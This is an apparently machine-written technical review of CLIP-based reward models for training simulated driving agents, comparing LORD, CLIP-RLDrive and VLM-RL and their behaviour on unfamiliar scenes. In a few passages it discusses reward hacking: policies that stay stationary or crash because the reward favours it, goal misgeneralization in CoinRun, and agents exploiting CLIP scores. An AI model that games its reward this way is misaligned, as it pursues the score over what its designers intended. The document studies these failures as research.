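# CLIP-based reward models for driving: unfamiliar scenes and misleading visual cues

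## How CLIP scores an image, and why the score is used as a reward

A CLIP-based reward model scores a picture of a road scene by how closely it matches a written sentence, such as "the road is clear". CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI released in 2021 for general image recognition. Researchers use the score to train driving software in a simulator, where the software tries out ways of driving and the training procedure reinforces those that raise the score. Engineers like the method because they can describe good driving in a sentence instead of a formula. Its weakness is that the score measures only how well a picture matches a sentence. The score can be wrong in places that look unlike the training data, and it can follow a visual feature that merely tends to accompany safe driving.

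### Learning to drive from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, with a number as the only feedback. *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) uses it to train a simulated car in CARLA, a driving simulator. At each time step the agent, the software controlling the car, receives an *observation*: a bird's-eye-view image (a top-down picture of the road around the car, with each object class in a flat colour), the current steering angle, throttle and speed, and the next 15 points on the planned route. The agent returns an *action*: one number between −1 and 1 for steering, from full left to full right, and another for the pedals, where positive values press the throttle and negative values the brake. The simulator then moves on by one step, and the agent gets a *reward*, a single number for the situation it has reached. The *policy* is the network being trained,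 which turns observations into actions.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over a whole drive, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum includes later rewards, a policy can learn to accept a slightly lower reward for braking now to avoid a crash two seconds later, but only if the crash would reduce the sum more than braking does. Anything the designer wanted but left out of the reward has no influence on training.

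Most driving research has relied on a hand-written reward, a formula that engineers compose from quantities such as speed, lane position and collisions. These formulas can easily reward the wrong behavior. The simplest one subtracts a point for a collision and gives zero otherwise. When Huang and colleagues trained cars on it for comparison, one version averaged 0.01 km/h, because a nearly stationary car rarely crashes. Adding a penalty for standing still can instead encourage crashes. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car that meets a fixed obstacle in its path. If the car loses, say, 1 point for each second at a standstill and 50 points for a crash, it scores better by ramming the obstacle than by waiting more than 50 seconds.

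Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how common such errors are. For the nine published rewards where they could calculate totals, they compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards give the crash the higher total. Under all nine, a car could crash more often than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still earn more by driving than by staying parked. That comparison isn't relevant to one of the nine, which came from work on a racing video game. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the formula by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way for one setting may have quite different effects in another.

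Some of what matters in traffic is also hard to capture in a formula based on distances and speeds. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian standing on the sidewalk and one stepping onto the road. Both may be nearly the same distance from the car, but the car should respond to them differently. People can easily describe this difference in words, and CLIP provides a way to turn such descriptions into a reward.

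### From captions to a score

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Contrastive training takes a batch of N pairs, computes how similar every image vector is to every text vector, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs become more similar and the N² − N false pairs less similar. With a batch size of 32,768, each batch has about a billion combinations.

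An earlier version of the system had to predict the exact words of each caption. Radford and colleagues switched to the easier task of matching texts to images because it achieved the same result with far less computation. The matching task doesn't specify which part of an image a caption refers to, and any feature that helps pick the right caption out of the batch serves the training objective equally well.

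The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. As an invented example with vectors of only three numbers, suppose a picture of an empty street has the vector (2, 1, 2), the sentence "the road is clear" has (2, 2, 1) and the sentence "two cars have collided" has (1, −2, 2). Each vector has length 3. For the first sentence the sum of products is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the second it is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44. The picture therefore matches the first sentence better. Doubling every entry of the picture's vector would change neither result, because the similarity depends only on the directions of the vectors.

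Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries or more, and the scores of competing sentences can be much closer together than in this example. In VLM-RL, Huang and colleagues rescaled a range of raw scores only 0.03 wide to run from 0 to 1.

The basic reward is then just this similarity:

r = sim(image, goal sentence)

The goal sentence, or language goal, describes a situation that the engineer wants. Its vector stays the same throughout training, so the text encoder needs to run only once, while the image encoder runs on every scored picture. CLIP's weights usually stay fixed. The formula takes only a picture and a sentence as inputs, so an action earns reward only through the picture it leads to.

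Speed is a major reason to use CLIP scores as rewards. *Reward-Zero* (2026), which applies CLIP similarity to robot tasks, reports a time of about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 2 seconds for methods that first have a larger model write a caption. In VLM-RL, Huang and colleagues trained for a million steps. If each step had one frame and frames were processed one after another, this would take about an hour and a half at 5 milliseconds per frame and more than three weeks at 2 seconds.

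### From robot arms to driving

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, tried nearly this formula on simulated robots. A controller learned to balance a double pendulum using the plain product of CLIP's two vectors as the reward. The same reward failed on three robot-arm tasks: pushing one puck close to another, stacking one block on another, and placing a block to the right of another. CLIP's vectors captured which objects were in the picture but not their positions relative to one another.

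To fix this, they generated new captions automatically. They used CLIP to locate each object in images of random arm and object positions, then applied simple rules to the pixel coordinates, such as calling one block "on the right of" another if its horizontal coordinate is larger. They fine-tuned CLIP on the resulting pairs of images and captions. With the fine-tuned model as its reward, the robot learned all three tasks about as well as it did with a reward that had access to the objects' true positions. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) explored related ways of stating a robot's goal, using internet images, hand sketches and short descriptions.

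In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024) used CLIP rewards *zero-shot*, meaning without fine-tuning CLIP on the task. A simulated humanoid learned to kneel with only the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" as its task description, although the rewards were worse when the rendered images looked little like photographs.

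Driving goals are harder to describe in a single sentence. Huang and colleagues point out in VLM-RL that "Put carrot in bowl" describes a state that a picture can show, while "drive safely" covers a great many pictures. Driving systems therefore tend to add a second sentence describing an unwanted situation, along with measurements from the vehicle. Some newer work no longer compares vectors. *DriveReward* (2026) presents a model that writes an assessment of a drive and explains its reasoning. DriveVLM-RL, also from 2026, still computes part of its reward from CLIP similarity.

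### What an unfamiliar scene is unfamiliar to

An input is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the data on which a system was trained. The term is ambiguous for a CLIP-based reward because at least three sets of data are involved. In VLM-RL, the *pretraining images* are the 2.32 billion captioned web pictures in LAION-2B, the collection used to train its open-source version of CLIP. The *scaling scenes* are the ones the researchers used to decide how to convert raw scores into rewards. Huang and colleagues chose their 0.03-wide band empirically, presumably on images from their own simulator. The *policy's training scenes* come from one CARLA map, Town 2, a compact European-style town.

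A scene can be familiar relative to one of these sets and unfamiliar relative to another. DriveVLM-RL gives CLIP bird's-eye-view images. A flat-coloured, top-down drawing of a junction in the training town is very familiar to the policy, which has learned from such drawings. The same drawing is probably unusual among the captioned web pictures used to train CLIP, since most of those are presumably photographs and few show a road as coloured blocks. A photograph of a motorway in snow would be unfamiliar to the policy but probably ordinary among the web pictures.

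The scenes used to set the score range can affect how well the reward works in a new town. If every image there scored above the top of the range, the conversion would clip them all to the maximum reward, and good and bad driving would earn the same. These scenes are easy to overlook because people don't usually think of choosing a range as training.

CLIP's scores can still be accurate for images unlike those it was pretrained on. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes training CLIP on a pretraining set after removing the images most similar to six standard test collections. Accuracy fell most on a collection of sketches, by about 11 per cent in relative terms. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment tested only whether CLIP could identify the kind of object in a picture. A driving reward has to separate a safe gap between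 two cars from an unsafe one, which is a finer distinction and one that web captions seldom mention.

### Spurious cues

A *spurious cue* is a visual feature that often appears with the intended subject in the training data but isn't part of what defines it. Snow is a spurious cue for polar bears. Most photographs of them include snow, so a network that has learned to detect white ground will label most of them correctly but mislabel a polar bear standing on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a dataset built on this idea, with 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings. CLIP models do markedly worse on it when the surroundings are unusual.

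*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background only partly explains that gap. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the animals the same and changing only the background. In that test, OpenAI's CLIP classified waterbirds correctly 88.3 per cent of the time against water and 70.1 per cent against land.

People use context too, so using it is not in itself a fault. *Spawrious* (2023) counts it as a fault when the cue alone is enough to produce the answer, with the object missing from the picture. A reward model is especially vulnerable to this failure, because training pushes the policy towards whatever pictures raise the score, including pictures that show the cue but not safe driving. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, a post about the humanoid experiments, named resistance to this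 pressure as the first major open question about the method. They had seen what looked like exploitation of the score with smaller CLIP models, but not with larger ones.

### A failing reward and a failing policy

A driving policy can fail in a new town even when the reward model is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar failure in a video game called CoinRun. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. The reward was still correct, but the policy had learned to reach the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a replication, and found that varying the coin's position more during training enabled the agent to cope with moved coins.

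The reward model can also fail in a place where the policy drives well. For example, a town's red bus lanes might push CLIP's score for "the road is clear" below its score for a collision, but a policy that learned elsewhere to stay in its lane and keep its distance may still drive through without trouble.

The two failures need different tests. Researchers test the policy by letting it drive in the new town and counting arrivals and crashes. To test the reward model, they would collect drives from that town that people agree are good or bad, then check whether the good ones get a higher total reward. Knox and colleagues made this comparison with the parked car and the crash.

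The difference matters more because the reward model is normally used only during training. In DriveVLM-RL, Huang and colleagues remove CLIP and every other vision-language component once training ends, so an error in the reward can affect driving only through what the policy learned from it. The policy keeps any habits it learned from CLIP's errors in the training town wherever it drives, but errors CLIP would make only in another town have no effect unless training resumes there with the same reward. A high success rate in an unfamiliar town is therefore evidence about the policy, but it doesn't show whether the reward model could have told good driving from bad there.

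## How driving systems turn CLIP scores into rewards

An error in CLIP's score affects the policy only through the reward formula, and driving systems use quite different formulas. LORD rewards the agent when images look unlike a collision. In CLIP-RLDrive, CLIP picks one of three actions, and the agent gets a bonus for taking it. VLM-RL converts the score into a target speed and rewards the agent for driving at that speed.

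### LORD: reward for looking unlike a collision

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, start from the difficulty that "drive safely" fits too many different pictures to give CLIP a definite target. A collision is much easier to picture, so they describe the situation to avoid and reward distance from it:

r = 1 − sim(image, unwanted sentence)

In the general description, the sentence for the unwanted outcome is "a collision is happening". For pictures, it is the more specific "White car collides with a blue car."

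The colours come from how Ye and colleagues prepared the images. They ran their experiments in Highway-env, a simple motorway simulator that draws cars as coloured rectangles seen from above. They thought these drawings were probably unlike anything in CLIP's pretraining data, so they replaced the rectangles with more realistic pictures of cars, white for the agent's car and blue for the others. They also removed the background and cropped each image to a square around the agent's car. CLIP scored the resulting images without fine-tuning. They report no run with the original rectangles, so the effect of the redrawing is unknown.

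The policy received a list of nearby vehicles with their positions, speeds and headings, not these pictures, and it chose between changing lane and changing speed. CLIP ran only during training, which used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action in small steps.

A single picture also does not show speed. Two cars ten metres apart look the same whether the gap is closing or growing. Ye and colleagues therefore built two other versions of LORD without CLIP. One uses a video model that compares the last 30 frames, about two seconds, with the collision sentence. The other uses a language model that compares the sentence with a written description of the time left before a collision, calculated from the simulator's data.

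They trained every policy on a four-lane road and tested it there and on five-lane roads with denser traffic. Success in these tests doesn't mean reaching a destination. A run succeeded if the car drove for 30 time steps without a collision. Each policy had 17 runs per setting, and the published percentages convert to these numbers of successful runs:

| Reward during training | 4 lanes, density 2 (as in training) | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
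|---|---|---|---|
| LORD with images (CLIP) | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| LORD with video | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| LORD with text | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Constant reward at every step | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Hand-written reward for survival and speed | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| CLIP similarity to "White car drives safely." | 12 | 8 | 5 |

In the densest traffic, the CLIP version had one more successful run than the hand-written reward and two more than the constant reward. Differences this small could easily be chance, and Ye and colleagues do not report repeating the training.

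The constant reward is an especially useful comparison because LORD's formula is probably close to a constant. If the similarity to the collision sentence were 0.20 on an open road and 0.25 just before a crash, the reward would be 0.80 and 0.75 respectively. Since a crash ends the run, the agent would get about 0.8 for every further step it survives, while the image would change the reward by only 0.05. Most of the incentive to avoid crashes would then come from the 1 in the formula. The two policies differ most clearly in distance. In the training setting, the car trained with CLIP covered 694 metres on average, compared with 610 for the one trained on the constant reward and 930 for the one with the hand-written reward.

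In the middle setting, 15 of 17 runs succeeded with the collision sentence, against 8 with "White car drives safely." That gap is hard to put down to luck in the test runs, but it may not come only from describing danger instead of safety, because the two rewards also use different formulas. The safe-driving reward is the similarity itself, with no 1 in front. If that similarity varied between 0.20 and 0.25, up to a fifth of the reward would depend on the picture, and errors in CLIP's score would matter more relative to the reward for surviving. Adding a constant to the safe-driving reward would have shown how much of the gap came from the wording. The language-model version also did better with the collision sentence on the five-lane roads, but the formulas differ in that comparison too.

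Ye and colleagues plotted the reward against the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed, and found lower rewards in collisions than in other situations. The reward also tended to fall as a collision came closer, most visibly at short distances. This is evidence that CLIP's score tracked danger in the redrawn simulator. The tests on five-lane roads don't show whether it would do so in new scenes, because they didn't use CLIP.

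### CLIP-RLDrive: a bonus for agreeing with CLIP

*CLIP-RLDrive* (Doroudian and Taghavifar, 2024) uses CLIP to choose an action. The car has to turn left at a four-way intersection without traffic lights, also in Highway-env. Its path is fixed, and once a second the agent chooses to slow down, keep its speed or speed up. The policy's input is the last four greyscale top-down frames, which give it some information about motion.

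Before training the policy, they collected 500 images of the intersection and paired each with a one-sentence instruction for the car. They then fine-tuned only the last layer of ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, for 15 passes through these pairs. Freezing the other layers saves computation and preserves most of what CLIP learned from web images, which helps when there are so few examples.

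The reward for each step of driving then works as follows:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the current view of the intersection into a vector, and its text encoder does the same for three sentences, one for each possible action.
2. The action whose sentence has the highest similarity to the image becomes CLIP's suggestion.
3. If the agent's action matches the suggestion, it receives R = R_basic + 1.2 × sim(image, suggested instruction). If not, it receives only R_basic.

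R_basic is a hand-written reward: 1 point for keeping an efficient speed, 2 points for reaching the destination and −5 for a collision.

Here the bonus depends on the action itself, given the picture at the time, whereas LORD rewards an action only through the picture it leads to. This method is close to imitation, because CLIP was fine-tuned on the researchers' own instructions and the agent earns a bonus for following them. If CLIP suggested "faster" while another car was crossing, the agent could earn up to 1.2 points for accelerating, but it would still lose 5 for a crash. The hand-written penalty therefore gives some protection against bad suggestions, at least when the agent can link the crash to the action that caused it.

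Doroudian and Taghavifar compared PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the one with the highest. Each agent trained for 8,000 steps and then drove 100 test episodes. The table lists success, collision and time-out rates in per cent, in that order. A time-out means the car didn't finish its turn within 30 seconds.

| Training method | 1 other vehicle | 3 other vehicles | 6 other vehicles |
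|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with CLIP | 96 / 4 / 0 | 84 / 16 / 0 | 72 / 28 / 0 |
| DQN without CLIP | 70 / 30 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| PPO with CLIP | 38 / 8 / 54 | 38 / 20 / 42 | 26 / 26 / 48 |
| PPO without CLIP | 78 / 22 / 0 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 56 / 44 / 0 |

The paper's abstract compares DQN's 96 per cent success rate with PPO's 38 per cent. Both agents trained with CLIP, so this compares two learning algorithms and does not show what CLIP added. Compared with training without CLIP, the bonus raised DQN's success rate from 70 to 96 per cent with one other vehicle and lowered PPO's from 78 to 38.

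PPO's collision rate also fell, from 22 to 8 per cent, but more than half of its runs ended before the car reached its destination. Doroudian and Taghavifar attribute this to its uneven speed. They also found that the PPO agent often departed from CLIP's suggestions, especially to slow down, while the DQN agent mostly followed them. The bonus may have contributed to the time-outs, because the agent can collect it at every step and a slow turn gives it more chances to do so than a quick one. Nobody has tested that explanation, and training lasted only 8,000 steps, compared with a million for VLM-RL.

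None of the reported tests used a scene clearly different from the 500 fine-tuning images. They all used the same intersection, left turn and simulator graphics, and varied only the number of other vehicles (one, three or six). Training episodes started with five, and more could appear, so even the busiest test was probably close to what the agent had encountered before. Doroudian and Taghavifar don't say how many vehicles the fine-tuning images contained.

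The paper also reports no accuracy for CLIP on images held back from fine-tuning. It shows CLIP's predictions for a few randomly chosen scenes, without saying whether those scenes were among the 500. The results are evidence that the bonus can help one learning algorithm at one intersection. They don't show whether CLIP would suggest sensible actions at a roundabout, or even at the same intersection with the cars drawn differently.

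### VLM-RL: from two sentences to a target speed

In VLM-RL, Huang and colleagues argue that LORD gives the agent too little guidance, because it describes only what to avoid. When they tried LORD's reward in the CARLA simulator, the car barely moved. They compare learning to drive with learning to cook a steak, where it helps to hear what a good one looks like as well as a burnt one. Their reward therefore starts from a pair of contrasting goals:

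c = 0.5 × sim(image, "the road is clear with no car accidents") − 0.5 × sim(image, "two cars have collided with each other on the road")

Subtracting the two similarities removes some of what the sentences have in common. If v is the image vector and p and n are the vectors of the wanted and unwanted sentences, all scaled to length 1, then the score is c = v · (p − n) / 2. Both sentences mention cars and a road, so a picture should gain little just from showing them. The invented street picture, with similarities of 0.89 and 0.44, would score about 0.22.

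**Rescaling.** Real scores are much closer to zero. Huang and colleagues cut off everything below −0.03 and above 0, then stretch what remains to run from 0 to 1:

s = (clip(c, −0.03, 0) + 0.03) / 0.03

For example, a raw score of −0.012 becomes (−0.012 + 0.03) / 0.03 = 0.6. Scores of 0 or more become 1, and scores of −0.03 or less become 0.

The whole band lies below zero. A score of 0 means that the picture matches both sentences equally well, and −0.03 means that it matches the collision sentence better by 0.06. So wherever the rescaled score varies, CLIP scores the picture as closer to "two cars have collided" than to "the road is clear". The method can still work, because CLIP only has to give safer pictures higher scores than more dangerous ones. But the researchers' choice of band, rather than which sentence matches better, determines what counts as a clear road.

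**Target speed.** The rescaled score doesn't go to the agent as a reward. It sets a target speed, as a fraction of a maximum speed, and the agent earns more the closer it drives to that target:

v_target = s × v_max

r_speed = 1 − |v − v_target| / v_max

With a maximum speed of 30 km/h and s = 0.6, the target is 18 km/h. A car driving at 18 km/h gets 1, a car at 24 km/h gets 0.8 and a stationary car gets 0.4. If a hazard then lowers s to 0, the stationary car gets 1 and the car at 18 km/h gets 0.4.

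With this step, VLM-RL rewards the agent for driving at a speed that suits the CLIP score, whatever that score is, whereas LORD rewards it for reaching images with better scores. Under VLM-RL, a car waiting behind an obstacle can therefore earn as much per step as one cruising along an empty street.

Huang and colleagues show this in a recorded drive towards a stationary vehicle. The reward stayed near zero while the car approached at speed, rose as it slowed, and was highest while it stood still behind the obstacle. The reward dropped sharply when the car moved off again with the obstacle still in place.

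They also give a proof that training moves the policy towards images that match the wanted sentence and away from those that match the unwanted one. The proof treats c as the whole reward, so it doesn't apply to the speed-matching formula they describe for training. With that formula, too low a score on a clear road rewards the agent for driving slowly or stopping, and too high a score near a hazard rewards it for driving fast. Because the band is narrow, a small error in the raw score can shift the target speed considerably.

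**Lane, heading and stability.** The speed reward is then multiplied by three factors between 0 and 1:

r_synthesis = r_speed × f_center × f_angle × f_stability

The first factor measures how close the car is to the middle of its lane, the second how well it points along the road, and the third how steadily it holds its position in the lane. All three come from vehicle measurements and don't involve CLIP. Because r_speed is multiplied by these factors, high speed can't make up for poor lane keeping the way it can in the many hand-written rewards that add such terms. For example, a car with r_speed = 1 that scores 0.9 for position, 0.9 for heading and 0.2 for stability gets about 0.16.

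Multiplication also makes the effect of these factors depend on CLIP's score. If CLIP mistakes an open road for a collision while the car is driving near its maximum speed, r_speed is close to 0. The whole product is then close to 0, so the agent gets almost no reward for steering well until it slows down.

**Task reward.** The last step adds a reward for completing the task:

r = r_task + ρ × r_synthesis

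Here r_task is 1 when the agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, and ρ sets the weight of the other term. Only r_task refers to the destination.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix doesn't fully match these equations. One listing replaces the rescaling with 1 − clip(c, −0.03, 0), which always lies between 1 and 1.03. Taken literally, this would set the target speed to at least the maximum in every scene, even during a collision. Another listing rescales correctly but leaves out the task reward. In the recorded drive, stopping behind the obstacle earned the highest reward, which fits the equations in the main text but not the first listing.

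Huang and colleagues trained the policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards some randomness in the policy's actions. The system saves each picture with the action taken, and CLIP scores the saved pictures later in batches, so the simulator does not have to pause for CLIP at every step.

Huang and colleagues tested the pairing of sentences by training versions with only one of the two. On ten routes in the training town, the success rate was 93 per cent with both sentences, 77 per cent with only the collision sentence and 75 per cent with only the clear-road sentence. The average collision speeds were 0.02, 0.94 and 1.47 km/h respectively. Each figure is an average over three training runs, which makes the results more reliable than LORD's comparison of sentences. But the similarity to a single sentence would normally lie well outside the band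 from −0.03 to 0, so the single-sentence versions presumably needed a different band. Huang and colleagues don't give one in their account of this experiment, and some of the difference in results may come from how well each band suited its scores.

They also make a theoretical case for the pair. They prove that if a small disturbance moves the image vector by some distance, c changes by no more than that distance, and conclude that a policy trained on contrasting goals is more robust than one trained on a single goal. But the same limit holds for a single similarity, so the proof doesn't favour the pair. That leaves only the informal argument that a disturbance is unlikely to distort both similarities in the same direction at once. The limit also applies before the rescaling, which multiplies any change inside the band by about 33.

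### Which images CLIP receives in VLM-RL

The policy in VLM-RL receives a coloured bird's-eye-view image, but different parts of the paper point to different inputs for CLIP.

The written descriptions suggest that CLIP receives camera images. In the section on CLIP's settings, Huang and colleagues say that they resized "the original CARLA camera images" to 224 × 224 pixels for its input. Elsewhere they say that the reward comes from the vehicle's on-board camera. In describing the training procedure, they also list the raw image for CLIP separately from the processed information for the policy.

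Huang and colleagues' illustrations suggest that CLIP scores a view from above. Their comparison of CLIP models of different sizes shows a side collision as a series of bird's-eye views next to the scores. They may have chosen that view only so that readers could see the accident, but the largest model's score fell to −0.14 during the collision, and a camera facing forwards might have missed much of an impact from the side.

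A virtual camera above the car would fit most of these passages, since its pictures would be both camera images and bird's-eye views. The word "camera" doesn't rule out flat colours, because CARLA also has a segmentation camera that colours each object by its class. The evidence best supports the reading that CLIP receives ordinary camera pictures, but the viewpoint is unclear from the paper.

The kind of image CLIP scores affects which changes of scene could disturb the reward. A camera picture of a new town may contain different buildings, road surfaces, shadows and weather. A flat-coloured drawing leaves out most of these differences and mainly shows the layout of the road and the positions of the vehicles. However, the drawing is probably further from CLIP's pretraining images than a camera picture is.

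### The three designs compared

| | LORD, image version | CLIP-RLDrive | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Ye and colleagues | Doroudian and Taghavifar | Huang and colleagues |
| Simulator and task | Highway-env, motorway traffic | Highway-env, left turn at one intersection | CARLA, routes through a town |
| Image for CLIP | Top-down view with realistic cars and no background | Top-down view of the intersection | Probably camera pictures; viewpoint unclear |
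| Sentences | "White car collides with a blue car." | One instruction for each of three actions | One for a clear road, one for a collision |
| Fine-tuning of CLIP | None | Last layer, on 500 images with instructions | None |
| Use of the similarity | Subtracted from 1 to give the reward | Selects an action and sets the bonus for taking it | Sets a target speed |
| Other parts of the reward | None | Speed, collision and arrival | Lane position, heading, stability and task success |
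| Input to the policy | List of nearby vehicles | Four greyscale top-down frames | Coloured bird's-eye view, vehicle state and route |

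## What unfamiliar scenes do to CLIP's scores

The reward can only be as good as CLIP's scores, so it matters how those scores change when the pictures are unfamiliar. Most of the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers have CLIP choose written labels for pictures of objects and compare its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of picture. A few experiments also measure how an unfamiliar look affects a reward.

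### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The usual starting point is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Several companion test sets show the same kinds of object in new photographs (ImageNetV2), black-and-white sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), artwork (ImageNet-R), and photographs with random backgrounds and unusual angles (ObjectNet). Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines why CLIP loses less.

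A more accurate classifier tends to do better on every test set, so comparing raw accuracies would be misleading. Researchers therefore use *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures beyond what its ImageNet accuracy would predict:

ρ = acc(unfamiliar pictures) − β(acc(ImageNet))

Here β is a curve fitted to the results of many ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Fang and colleagues considered five possible sources of CLIP's high ρ: the number of training images, the choice of images, learning from captions, the written prompts at test time, and the contrastive training method. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset of the same images lowers accuracy but leaves ρ unchanged.

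To test the role of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on these captions using CLIP's method, and another with the same image encoder on the photographs' ordinary class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far less than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

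They then did the reverse, keeping a varied set of pictures but removing most of the language. CLIP trained on about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures reached 37.9 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 per cent on the unfamiliar test sets. A second model learned from the pictures alone and was then fine-tuned on labels found by a simple search for class names in the captions. It reached 35.7 and 18.8 per cent, with similar effective robustness. Tests of more than a hundred prompt variations and of other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet didn't explain CLIP's advantage either. Of the five factors, only the choice of training images made a large difference. Stating a driving reward's goal in words therefore doesn't, by itself, protect it against unfamiliar scenes.

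Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained separate CLIP models on images from six web sources and found that no source was best on every test. Pictures from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while pictures from the forum site Reddit gave the most robustness to ObjectNet's odd angles and backgrounds. When they mixed two sources, the resulting model's robustness fell between those of the two single-source models, whether they used 7.5 million pictures from each or all 30 million from both. Their models were much smaller than those in recent driving systems, but the result suggests that training on a bigger web collection does not necessarily make a model more robust to a particular change of scene.

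*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet reduced its robustness, although much of it remained. This is a reason for caution about the fine-tuning in CLIP-RLDrive, though that changed only the last layer. The paper also cites a finding that CLIP's robustness advantage over other models disappears when the comparison starts from a collection of Flickr pictures instead of ImageNet, so whether CLIP appears robust depends on which pictures count as familiar.

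### When a whole style is missing from pretraining

CLIP's strong performance on sketches does not seem to come simply from having seen many sketches in training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* trained CLIP without the pretraining images closest to the sketch test set, and the model still scored 44.8 per cent on it. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would reach only about 14 per cent, so CLIP kept an effective robustness of about 31 points.

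But the pruning removed only close matches. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, similar sketches of dogs went, while sketches of other animals stayed. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, went back to the question, with several of the same researchers, and removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand and trained a classifier to separate natural images from *renditions*, meaning sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. From a web collection of about 200 million images they extracted 57 million that were almost all natural, and trained CLIP on those. They also removed pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets. The accuracies on the cleaned test sets, in per cent, were:

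| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When CLIP was trained without renditions such as sketches, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, but its accuracy on natural images didn't fall. In the earlier experiment, at least 6.4 per cent of the training images, around 11 million, were still renditions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues think these may have kept the model's accuracy on sketches high.

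The second experiment is the better guide to how CLIP handles an unfamiliar kind of picture, because it made one kind unfamiliar. It tested only one change of style, and its largest training set had 57 million images, compared with 2.32 billion for the version of CLIP used in VLM-RL. But the performance loss was about the same at every size from 4 million to 57 million images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist in larger sets. The practical question for a driving scene is therefore whether the pretraining images included enough pictures of that general kind.

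### Changes within photographs

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 other classifiers on ImageNet photographs annotated with ten visual factors, such as an object's size, pose or background. After accounting for overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the others on six factors, including unusual colours, textures and sizes. They did worse when the object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible, and they had no clear advantage with unusual backgrounds.

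The training data mattered here too, and no one way of training was best on every measure. CLIP models trained on LAION, the open web dataset used to train VLM-RL's version of CLIP, handled unusual shapes better than those trained on OpenAI's data but were worse with unusual poses and backgrounds. Tu and colleagues also tested newer models, including SigLIP, a successor to CLIP with a different training loss. SigLIP was more robust but poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence was a poor guide to how often it was right.

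### Rewards in plain and realistic simulations

Rocamonde and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on rewards, because they trained agents on CLIP scores and changed only how the simulation looked. They began with two standard control tasks. In one, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The CLIP score was highest when the pole was upright and fell as the pole tilted, and training succeeded every time.

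In MountainCar, a car has to reach the top of a hill. The standard version has very plain graphics, and although CLIP's score peaked at roughly the right place, it rose and fell too irregularly along the way to train a successful agent. Adding realistic textures to the car and the mountain, combined with using a second sentence, produced a score that rose smoothly towards the summit, and agents succeeded every time at most settings.

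The second sentence describes the scene without the goal. For the humanoid it is "a humanoid robot", against the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". If s, b and g are the vectors of the picture, the baseline sentence and the goal sentence, all scaled to length 1, the reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

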